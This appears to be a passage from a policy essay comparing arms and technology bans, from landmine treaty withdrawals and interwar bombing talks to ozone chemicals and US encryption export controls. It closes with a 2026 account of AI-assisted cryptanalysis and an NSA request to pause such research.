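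The earlier inequality, p·R + S ≥ m + c, shows why the treaty was fragile for these countries. Russia had never joined, so their membership did not restrain the rival they feared most, and p·R was close to zero. With c also about zero, the inequality reduces to S ≥ m. A state on Russia's border would then stay only while the disgrace of leaving outweighed the military value of mines. In the 1990s that value looked small. A study of mine use in 26 conflicts, published by the ICRC in 1996, concluded that the limited military usefulness of mines did not justify the harm. In 2023 European general staffs saw Russian minefields, most of which probably mixed anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, do much to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive.

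S probably fell as well. Five neighbours leaving together could share the criticism that a single small country leaving a humanitarian treaty in 2015 would have faced alone, and by the time they left, the United States had supplied mines to Ukraine with little diplomatic damage. The parties' final report in Geneva expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. It is hard to tell from the outside how much each state was reacting to Russia and how much to the others.

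Military value explains the timing of the withdrawals less neatly than the governments' statements suggest. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, but no state gave notice of withdrawal from the mine treaty until June 2025. Legislation takes time, and the generals may not have been persuaded until the fighting of 2023. Doubts about American protection may also have contributed. The fighting and the doubts would both be reasons to want more weapons, and neither has to do with civilian demand.

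Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties, so a threat alone does not determine whether a country leaves. Norway's border with Russia is short and in the far north, while Finland's runs for more than 1,200 kilometres. Norway hosted the negotiations that produced the text of the mine treaty, so leaving would be more embarrassing for Norway than for Poland. These differences in exposure and diplomatic investment seem to explain Norway's choice better than civilian utility, which was the same for Norway as for Finland.

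### How much the remaining members count for

Supporters of the treaties reply that a few withdrawals are not a collapse. The five withdrawals took the mine treaty from 166 parties to 161, and Lebanon's accession has since made it 162. Lebanon's accession is more encouraging than a gain of one party would normally be, because the country has a hostile border of its own and fought a war across it as recently as 2024. The Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined in 2025, but the Marshall Islands has no army and Tonga's is tiny, so they had little to give up. The cluster munitions convention has 112 parties and has lost one.

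There is also evidence that the stigma against landmines affects governments that never signed the treaty. According to Abramson, the United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty came into force, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and was the largest funder of mine clearance. For more than twenty years, then, the United States largely behaved as if it had joined, even though it considered the weapon useful. But Human Rights Watch (2025) warned, before the exits from the treaty took effect, that they could erode basic principles of humanitarian law.

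The number of parties to the mine ban overstates how well it has held, because most of them have never badly wanted mines. Almost any state could make mines and so break the ban, but few have faced invasion by a stronger army. Ukraine is the clearest case of a party that has, and it is using mines. The five states that judged themselves next in line for invasion have left the treaty. Parties are leaving and breaking the rule in growing numbers, so the ban has eroded, though so far only in one region.

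The cluster munitions convention has done better on the same measure. Iraq and Afghanistan fought long wars as members without any confirmed use, although they were mostly fighting insurgents, who seldom gather in the large formations that cluster munitions are designed to hit. Someone used the weapons in northern Mali, another member, in May 2026, but investigators could not establish who. The ban therefore appears to have held among its parties so far. But the states on Russia's border that valued cluster munitions most had mostly stayed out from the start. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland never joined, and Lithuania joined but became the one state to leave.

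## Bans on things in wide civilian use: aircraft, bullets, nuclear blasting and refrigerants

The landmine withdrawals show that low civilian utility is not enough for a ban to hold, but it could still be necessary. Aircraft, expanding bullets, nuclear explosives and refrigerants are good tests of whether it is, because people had peaceful uses, or at least peaceful hopes, for all of them. A ban on one of them that held despite serious losses to civilians would be a counterexample. The ozone treaty comes closest to that, and the failure to ban bombing from the air is the strongest evidence that low civilian utility is necessary.

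### Bombs from balloons, 1899–1911

In December 1898 the Russian government suggested that a peace conference at The Hague ban the dropping of explosives from balloons. Armies had made little use of balloons by then, but people were already speculating about what aircraft might do, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. In July 1899 the conference adopted a declaration covering balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". According to the text published by the ICRC, the declaration ran for five years, applied only to wars between the parties, and stopped being binding in a war if a non-party joined it.

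Delegates objected to balloons mainly because nobody could aim weapons from them. They put a time limit on the ban because they expected someone to build a steerable airship from which aiming would be possible. Britain refused to ratify the ban. It ended on 4 September 1905 for the states that had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*).

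A second conference tried to revive the rule in 1907. Its *Declaration (XIV) Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) was to last until the close of a third conference, which never met, so on paper the ban never expired. But France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed the renewal. Britain had come to support it because it feared that air power would threaten its supremacy at sea. It deposited its ratification in November 1909, as recorded in the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, and by 1918 every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

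Military value explains the failure of the ban on bombing from the air much better than civilian demand does. States accepted the ban when such bombing was useless, and those that expected to be good at it dropped out once it looked promising. Civilian demand cannot have caused the failure, because there were no airlines in 1907 and the ban would not have affected them anyway.

### Airliners and bombers, 1932–1934

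Civil aviation was already important when the League of Nations opened its disarmament conference in Geneva in February 1932. Many people expected bombers to destroy cities in the first days of the next war. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes how British and American internationalists hoped to prevent this by putting aviation under international control, and how some wanted to give a world organisation its own air force.

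Airliners could carry bombs, and in April the French delegation set out this problem in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). Putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one, so any limit on air forces depended on stopping countries from using their civil fleets in war. If every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the most large airliners would have the strongest bomber force.

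France proposed to keep airliners but let only international bodies called Air Transport Unions own aircraft above a certain size. The unions would choose the routes, license companies to fly them and share out orders for new aircraft among the member states. The League could requisition the whole fleet. Countries would keep their smaller aircraft. France argued that the plan would save money by ending duplicate routes and reducing subsidies.

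On 23 July 1932 the conference resolved to abolish all bombing from the air between the parties, provided they could agree on how to make the rule effective. The conditions included limits on military aircraft, regulation of civil aircraft and an international regime for the larger ones. Three months later, De Madariaga (1932) wrote in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that a subcommittee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, their crews and their subsidies, but had not reached supervision and international control. The conference had also failed to agree on which military aircraft were offensive weapons.

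In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, told the conference that it could not abolish air forces without international control of civil aviation. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that such control was neither feasible nor desirable for the United States because of its geographical position, according to a newspaper report, *Regulation of Aviation*. By the summer of 1934 the conference was close to collapse.

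The fear that airliners would be converted into bombers was reasonable. The German airline Lufthansa began flying the Junkers Ju 52 in 1932, and within five years aircraft of that type were bombing Spanish towns. The ease of conversion, which corresponds to low distinguishability in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, blocked agreement. The potential loss to passengers mattered less, because airlines in 1932 carried few people and relied on subsidies, and the French plan would have kept them flying.

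The talks would probably have failed even if there had been no airliners. In May 1932 the conference's Air Commission voted 22 to 7 against a German proposal to class all military aviation as offensive and therefore subject to abolition or international control, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). The Treaty of Versailles had already abolished Germany's air force, so Germany had nothing to lose by the proposal, but most of the other countries did. Britain used bombers to control Iraq and the frontiers of India at much less cost than ground troops, and in 1933 it proposed to abolish bombing "except for police purposes in outlying regions", which other delegates ridiculed.

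The argument about civil aircraft may have been partly a pretext. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in French archives for the view that the plan's designers did not intend to disarm at all. The British evidence is mixed. Scovill's *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934* reports that air force leaders feared that abolishing military aircraft would favour countries with bigger airline fleets, and that France would have too much influence over an international airline system. But they also wanted to keep their own bombers. Germany's secret rearmament and its departure from the League in 1933 would have made disarmament very hard in any case.

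The 1932 talks are still the best evidence that civilian utility undermines bans. Delegates named civil aircraft as the obstacle in documents written before anyone knew how the talks would end, and the other cases mostly lack evidence of this kind. But states had also failed to agree on a lasting ban on bombing in 1907, before there were airlines, and bombing had much more military value by 1932.

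### Explosive and expanding bullets

The oldest modern ban on a weapon covers exploding bullets. European armies developed them in the 1860s to blow up ammunition wagons, and in 1867 the Russians altered their version to explode in soft tissue too. Tsar Alexander II then called for an international rule. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the parties agreed not to use explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars with each other. In 2018 the president of the ICRC praised the declaration as the first formal multilateral ban on a weapon, adopted before anyone had used the weapon and at the urging of the country that had developed it.

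That account is a little generous. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, cites Major Fosbery, a British officer whose exploding bullets had been used since 1863 to find the range in mountains. Fosbery wrote that they had a "strong moral effect" on the enemy. Russia also worried about the cost of an arms race. The ban later narrowed, once aircraft and armoured vehicles gave armies a reason to want small explosive rounds. States fired them in both world wars with little protest, and most lawyers now interpret the rule as forbidding only rounds meant to explode inside a person.

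Expanding bullets have a softer or hollow tip that flattens on impact, so they release most of their energy in the body and leave a much larger wound. In 1874 Sweden argued that the 1868 principle should cover the soft lead bullets then in use, which flattened in much the same way. Trobec explains in the second part of the same work that the proposal failed because replacing lead with harder metal would have cost too much. Smokeless powder later drove bullets so hard that they needed a hard metal jacket, which normally keeps them from flattening. Armies adopted jacketed bullets for their own reasons, and by 1899 they had little to lose by giving up expanding ones.

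Britain was the main exception. Its soldiers in India and Africa complained that jacketed bullets passed through their opponents without stopping them, so in the 1890s the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making expanding bullets. At The Hague in 1899 the British delegate defended them as necessary against "savages". Other powers outvoted him, partly because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. By 1907 Britain had accepted the rule to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullets.

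Civilians use expanding bullets widely. Police forces like them because they tend to stay in the person they hit, so they are less likely to injure a bystander. Hunters use them to kill quickly, and the law in England and Wales requires soft-nosed or hollow-nosed bullets for shooting deer with a rifle. The ban on using them in war has still largely held for more than a century.

However, the declaration applies only in war and took nothing from hunters or the police, so this is not a counterexample. The case is more useful as a test of whether easy access undermines a ban, as it seems to have done with chlorine in Syria. Any army could buy expanding bullets from ordinary manufacturers, but few have issued them for general use in war, most likely because armies do not much want them. Jacketed bullets usually put a soldier out of action, and they go through cover and body armour better than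 expanding ones. Armies can also legally use other bullets that cause similar wounds by tumbling or breaking apart.

According to Trobec, some states and legal writers now accept expanding bullets when soldiers do police-like work, such as freeing hostages. The conference paper *Treaties or taboos?* (2025) notes that researchers have not yet systematically analysed the taboo on these bullets, so explanations of why armies comply are still partly guesswork.

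### Whether early bans prepare later ones

Some scholars argue that an early ban is worth having even if it fails, because later negotiators build on it. Bullets are their best example. In 1899 delegates answered British objections by noting that Britain had accepted similar language in 1868, and a 1980 rule against weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect rests on the same principle of unnecessary suffering. These scholars apply the argument to bombing too. States never adopted the rules on air warfare that a commission of jurists drafted at The Hague in 1923, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1977 states agreed on treaty rules for air attacks on land targets.

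The example of bombing is much weaker. Seventy-eight years passed between the first ban and the 1977 rules, and in that time air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. States might well have written the same rules after the Second World War without the earlier attempts. Successful rules are also easy to trace back to earlier bans, but nobody keeps a list of the early bans that produced no later rules.

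Civilian utility may also affect when a ban is easiest to negotiate. An essay by the political theorist Neil Renic, published by the ICRC (2019), discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have come to depend on it. If so, negotiators should act before a civilian market grows. Renic adds in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best chance comes when people expect a battle-ready version soon, which fits the timing of the blinding laser ban. The balloon ban came before there was a civilian market and several years before there was a usable bomber, but it still lapsed.

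An early ban also has to cover weapons that its drafters cannot foresee. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) paid 450 national security law professionals to write legal opinions on an invented technology, varying the treaty's wording, the technology's novelty and whether the client wanted permission to use it. When rules were written in general terms, the lawyers tended to agree that the new technology was covered, even when their client would have preferred otherwise. Rules that were merely vague led to dispute. The 1899 declaration was well drafted by this standard, since "other new methods of a similar nature" plainly included aeroplanes. But states may refuse to renew a broadly worded rule because they can see that it will bind them.

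### Nuclear explosions for digging and gas

In the late 1950s the American Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for engineering. It carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The Sedan explosion of July 1962, at 104 kilotons, moved about 12 million tons of earth in Nevada and left a crater nearly 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Planners hoped to use such explosions to dig a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. Three later tests, in New Mexico and Colorado, fractured rock to release natural gas.

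The larger Soviet programme set off more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988 to create a reservoir, put out gas-well fires, hollow out underground storage and map the deep crust with seismic waves.

These hopes complicated the test bans, because a nuclear explosive for digging a canal works in the same way as a bomb. An observer can't tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test by the blast alone, and a government could use one to learn about weapons. Negotiators dealt with this differently in each treaty:

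- **1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty.** The Americans wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions but dropped it when the Soviets objected. The treaty bans explosions everywhere except underground, and also underground ones that spread radioactive debris abroad, which made large excavations difficult.
- **1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty.** The nuclear powers promised to share the benefits of peaceful explosions with states that gave up the bomb. In 1974 India, which had not joined, described its first nuclear test as peaceful.
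- **1974 and 1976, American–Soviet limits.** The two countries capped weapons tests at 150 kilotons, then needed a second treaty to apply the same cap to individual peaceful explosions and to provide for observers at large groups of them.

By then the Americans had mostly lost interest. The gas from the three tests was slightly radioactive, and no company sold it. Conventional explosives and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with pressurised fluid, could do much of the same work without fallout, and people living near the proposed sites objected. The programme ended in 1977. The Soviet Union carried out its last peaceful nuclear explosion in 1988.

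When talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1994, China was the only major power still pressing for an exception for peaceful explosions. In June 1996 it accepted a compromise: ten years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect, a conference can consider allowing such explosions, but only if every party present agrees. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

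As with Finland and landmines, the same item can be compared at different times, but here the nuclear explosive stayed much the same while its expected civilian value fell. That made a ban easier, because in 1965 it would have closed down a programme with powerful backers, and by 1996 there was hardly anything to close. The backers' estimates of civilian value deserve some suspicion, though, because many of them worked at the laboratories that designed the bombs.

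The fall in civilian value was not enough by itself to produce a treaty. In November 1977 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to suspend peaceful nuclear explosions as part of a complete test ban, which removed the main civilian objection. The treaty still took another nineteen years. American weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, the two sides had not settled how to verify a ban, and relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An agreement became possible only after the Cold War ended and the United States had begun to maintain its warheads without explosive tests.

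The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have never ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the summer of 1996. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

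### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals, not weapons, but it is the hardest case for the view that bans hold only on things civilians can spare. In the mid-1980s the world made roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year. People used them to cool food and buildings, blow foam for insulation and furniture, and clean electronic circuits. Halons protected computer rooms and aircraft from fire.

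Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons. The parties then tightened it faster than almost anyone had expected. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals.

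Substitutes did most to keep civilian losses down, and they varied by use. Spray cans switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were often cheaper. Electronics companies learned to clean circuits with water or to solder them in ways that needed no cleaning. Refrigerators and car air conditioners moved to related chemicals, either HCFCs, which do much less damage to the ozone layer, or HFCs, which do none. HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those as well. The treaty allowed exceptions where there was no good replacement. Asthma inhalers could use CFCs for years after 1996, and armies could keep recycled halon for tanks and aircraft.

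The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members or, later, export to them. Members also banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out to take over members' business would have found its largest markets closed. South Korea, a big exporter of such goods, joined in 1992. The trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention work the same way.

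Rich countries used payments to win over poorer ones, which had barely begun to use refrigeration and had done little to damage the ozone layer. The treaty let developing countries with low consumption of the chemicals delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

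The simple model treats whatever a state gives up as a loss, but CFCs also harmed the people who used them, because a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Sunstein's article cites estimates by the American Environmental Protection Agency that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs, and a government that gains from its own cuts has much less reason to cheat. These figures depend on heavy assumptions about the distant future, but the benefits would still exceed the cost if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

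Cheating did occur. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s, when a tax and shrinking supplies pushed up the price. Scientists later found that global emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen after 2012, when they should have been falling. They traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers seem to have been using it illegally. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. This kind of monitoring needs only air samples, so it exposes no trade secrets, but it shows only roughly where the gas comes from.

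Whether the Montreal Protocol is a counterexample depends on when one measures civilian utility. Civilians lost very little once substitutes arrived, which fits the claim. But CFCs still had considerable civilian utility when governments agreed in 1987 to halve production, since nobody could yet buy a good replacement for the ones in a car's air conditioner. The agreement then helped to reduce that utility by making substitutes worth developing, because companies knew that their customers would need them by a fixed date.

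The CFC ban is weaker evidence about weapons bans. A country that secretly kept making CFCs gained some cheap refrigerant but no military advantage over its neighbours, so the parties did not have the fear that had ruined the talks on bombers.

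## Export controls on encryption

While the United States government was restricting the export of encryption, the technology's civilian value grew from almost nothing until every bank and online shop depended on it. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. By contrast, the civilian value people expected from nuclear explosives shrank while diplomats were negotiating over tests.

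The United States restricted the export of encryption but did not ban it, so Americans could make, import and use any encryption they liked. The controls still affected products sold at home, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, officials used this reluctance to influence what Americans could buy.

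### What exporters could sell

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments and armies used strong encryption. The US State Department listed it as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, so a company needed an arms export licence to sell it abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and tries to decipher them, advised on licence applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, courts could not review a decision to list an item. Licensing officials also did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold something similar.

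The State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper who knows the encryption method can try keys until the message becomes readable. The table shows how long it takes to try every possible key at 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000.

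| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, the search finds the key about halfway through. Lengthening the key from 40 to 56 bits doubles the work 16 times, a factor of 65,536, so a search that took 12 seconds would take nine days. At 128 bits it would take nearly nine billion times the age of the universe.

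Forty-bit keys were weak even against the slower computers in use when the limit applied. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took about eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a message from the Netscape web browser, using spare time on about 120 computers.

The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. IBM had designed the original cipher with a 128-bit key and shortened the key after discussions with the NSA. Exporters could sell some DES products to financial institutions and American-controlled subsidiaries, but not to the general public.

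Some companies adopted compromises. From 1996, the foreign edition of Lotus Notes, an email program, used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while other attackers had to guess all 64.

### Banks, free software and the Clipper chip

Older ciphers require both sides to share a secret key in advance, which a shop cannot do with a customer it has never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Soon afterwards three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which lets anyone lock a message with a published key but lets only the holder of the matching private key unlock it. Banks already needed encryption for transfers, and shops needed it too when they moved onto the web in the 1990s.

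Free software spread the same methods outside the market. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover print. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

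The Clinton administration first tried to promote strong encryption that the government could decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key needed to decrypt a chip's calls, and would release it to investigators with legal authority. Companies and privacy groups objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that let American officials listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and the plan had failed by 1996.

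Officials then offered to permit exports of encryption products that included "key recovery", a feature that lets a third party unlock messages. They retreated from this policy within two years.

| Date | What exporters could sell |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department took over commercial encryption. Companies could export 56-bit keys if they promised to add key recovery within two years, and keys of any length if the product already had it |
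| May 1997 | Any key length in products built for financial transactions |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys almost everywhere, with no promise about recovery. Any key length for insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants |
| January 2000 | Any key length in retail products, and for nearly all private customers, except in seven countries that Washington classed as sponsors of terrorism |

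Most of these sales still needed a one-time government review. The 1996 move to the Commerce Department changed less than it seemed to, because many of the old conditions stayed and the Justice Department gained a vote on export policy.

### What the courts held

Many accounts credit a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein with ending the controls. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle, which built a cipher out of a hash function, a routine that reduces data to a short fingerprint. The government let people export hash functions freely but required a licence for ciphers, and Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that the program, a paper about it and instructions in English were munitions, though it later exempted the paper.

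Bernstein sued, and in 1996 and 1997 a federal district court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's replacement violated it. The rules stayed in force during the government's appeal.

On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one against the export controls in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority objected that scientists had to get permission before publishing, that officials had unlimited discretion to refuse, and that applicants had neither a firm deadline for a decision nor a right to go to court. But it stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell programs. The dissenting judge thought that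 most people want encryption code for what it does, not for the ideas in it.

That decision never took effect. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government then changed its rules, and the rehearing never happened. In July 2003 the district court ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to bring the case (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, attributes this outcome to a government strategy of easing the rules whenever they seemed likely to be struck down and promising not to prosecute.

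Other courts were divided. In *Karn v. Department of State*, the State Department had allowed the export of a book of source code but refused to license the same code on a diskette, and a judge in Washington rejected a challenge to that refusal. In *Junger v. Daley*, another federal appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back without striking down the rules. None of the three cases ended in a final judgment against the controls.

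### Why the government gave up

Free-speech law cannot be the main reason the government loosened export controls on encryption. It had already loosened the rules in 1997 and 1998, before any appeals court had ruled, and the reasoning in Bernstein covered source code, while most companies were selling finished programs. The lawsuits probably explain part of the final package. The rules of January 2000 were less strict on source code than the government's first proposal, and a month later the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his program online.

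Foreign supply is a stronger candidate explanation. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposed the controls, judged foreign products as good as American ones or better and named ciphers such as IDEA, which was developed in Switzerland. If so, foreign buyers could get strong encryption without American suppliers, and the controls mainly affected which companies sold it to them.

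Estimates of the lost sales varied widely. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, put them at at least a few hundred million dollars a year. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that also supported Bernstein in court, estimated losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, or roughly $7 billion to $19 billion a year. The institute counted knock-on effects across the economy, which explains much of the gap. Any estimate was also uncertain, because nobody could observe the sales that companies would have made without the controls.

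Officials argued that foreign supply would not defeat the controls, because the countries able to make good encryption were mostly allies that would restrict it too. They got part of what they wanted in December 1998, when the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But within a year the United States had announced that its companies could sell retail products abroad with keys of any length. If competition from uncontrolled foreign products had been the only problem, the United States would have had less reason to relax its rules just as its allies were tightening theirs.

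Encryption software was also easy to copy, as PGP showed, so the controls worked better against ordinary customers than against people who took trouble to hide from the NSA. Those people could download a free program. Most others used whatever came with their computer, and the large American companies that supplied it obeyed the rules. Netscape and Microsoft shipped browsers with 40-bit encryption abroad for years.

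Rising civilian demand is the explanation that best fits the record. The government exempted customers roughly in the order they could show a legitimate need for strong encryption, starting with banks, then insurers, hospitals and online merchants. A bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members. The committees responsible for the armed forces and intelligence opposed the bill and rewrote it to keep strict controls.

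The military value of the controls did not fall in the same period. Officials wanted to read foreign messages, which became harder but no less useful as more people used encryption. The reverse happened with landmines in Finland and Poland, where military value rose and civilian utility stayed at zero. Foreign supply and copying grew along with civilian demand, so the comparison does not isolate its effect, but foreign companies made encryption products largely because civilians wanted to buy them. The growth of civilian utility was probably the main reason the controls collapsed.

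The case is much weaker evidence about treaties. One government could drop these controls at any time, without asking a rival to do the same or fearing that a rival would cheat. The controls also achieved a delay, which is the usual aim of export controls. For most of the 1990s, foreigners who bought ordinary American software got encryption that a determined attacker could break. How much intelligence the NSA gained from this is not public.

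### The weak keys that stayed behind

The delay also weakened security in a way that nobody accounted for at the time. To comply with the export rules, programmers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" modes into the software that browsers and websites use to set up secure connections. Many programs continued to support these modes after 2000, when nobody needed them anymore.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could make them use a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the export rules had generally allowed. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table, because an attacker can break one by splitting a large number into its prime factors, which is far quicker than trying every key. Factoring a 512-bit number took several hours, with rented computing costing about $100. More than a third of the websites whose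 certificates browsers trusted accepted the weak keys.

Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on export-grade keys for the method Diffie and Hellman had invented. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains. Browser makers and website owners fixed both flaws, but the old rules had left American and foreign users vulnerable for fifteen years after the controls ended. Any estimate of what civilians lose from a restriction on software ought to include this kind of damage, even though it is hard to foresee.

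### Hacking tools and the 2013 control

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also agreed to license exports connected with "intrusion software", meaning software built to evade a computer's defences and then take data or run its own instructions. Britain and France had proposed the controls after European companies sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

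The drafters knew that security researchers also write intrusion software, so they left the software itself off the list. Instead, they controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate it, and the technology for developing it. But a researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and sends an explanation to the manufacturer, who may be in another country. Companies also hire testers to attack their networks with much the same tools that criminals use. Both activities could still require a licence, depending on how each government interpreted the text.

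In May 2015, the Commerce Department proposed American export rules for intrusion software and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences to keep handling reports of security flaws. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying. The department shelved its proposal, and in 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. American rules took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

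The drafters wanted to control spyware sold to repressive governments. Few people defended those sales, and the spyware had little civilian utility except to the companies that sold it. But the drafters defined it by what the software does, so the definition also covered defensive tools that do the same things. Fixing the definition took four years. Lawmakers would face the same difficulty in defining AI systems that can attack computers.

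### The request to pause code-breaking research

In the 1990s the NSA wanted other countries to use encryption it could break. By December 2026 it was urging American organisations to adopt encryption that AI would not help anyone break, and had reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses.

Until then the companies had published such findings. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks that researchers had found with an AI model, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published further work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

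Other discoveries stayed secret. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption because AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

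In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said American laboratories were not the only ones doing research. Johnson (2026) interprets this remark as resistance to restrictions on the research, and adds that nobody has said publicly which standards are affected or how badly.

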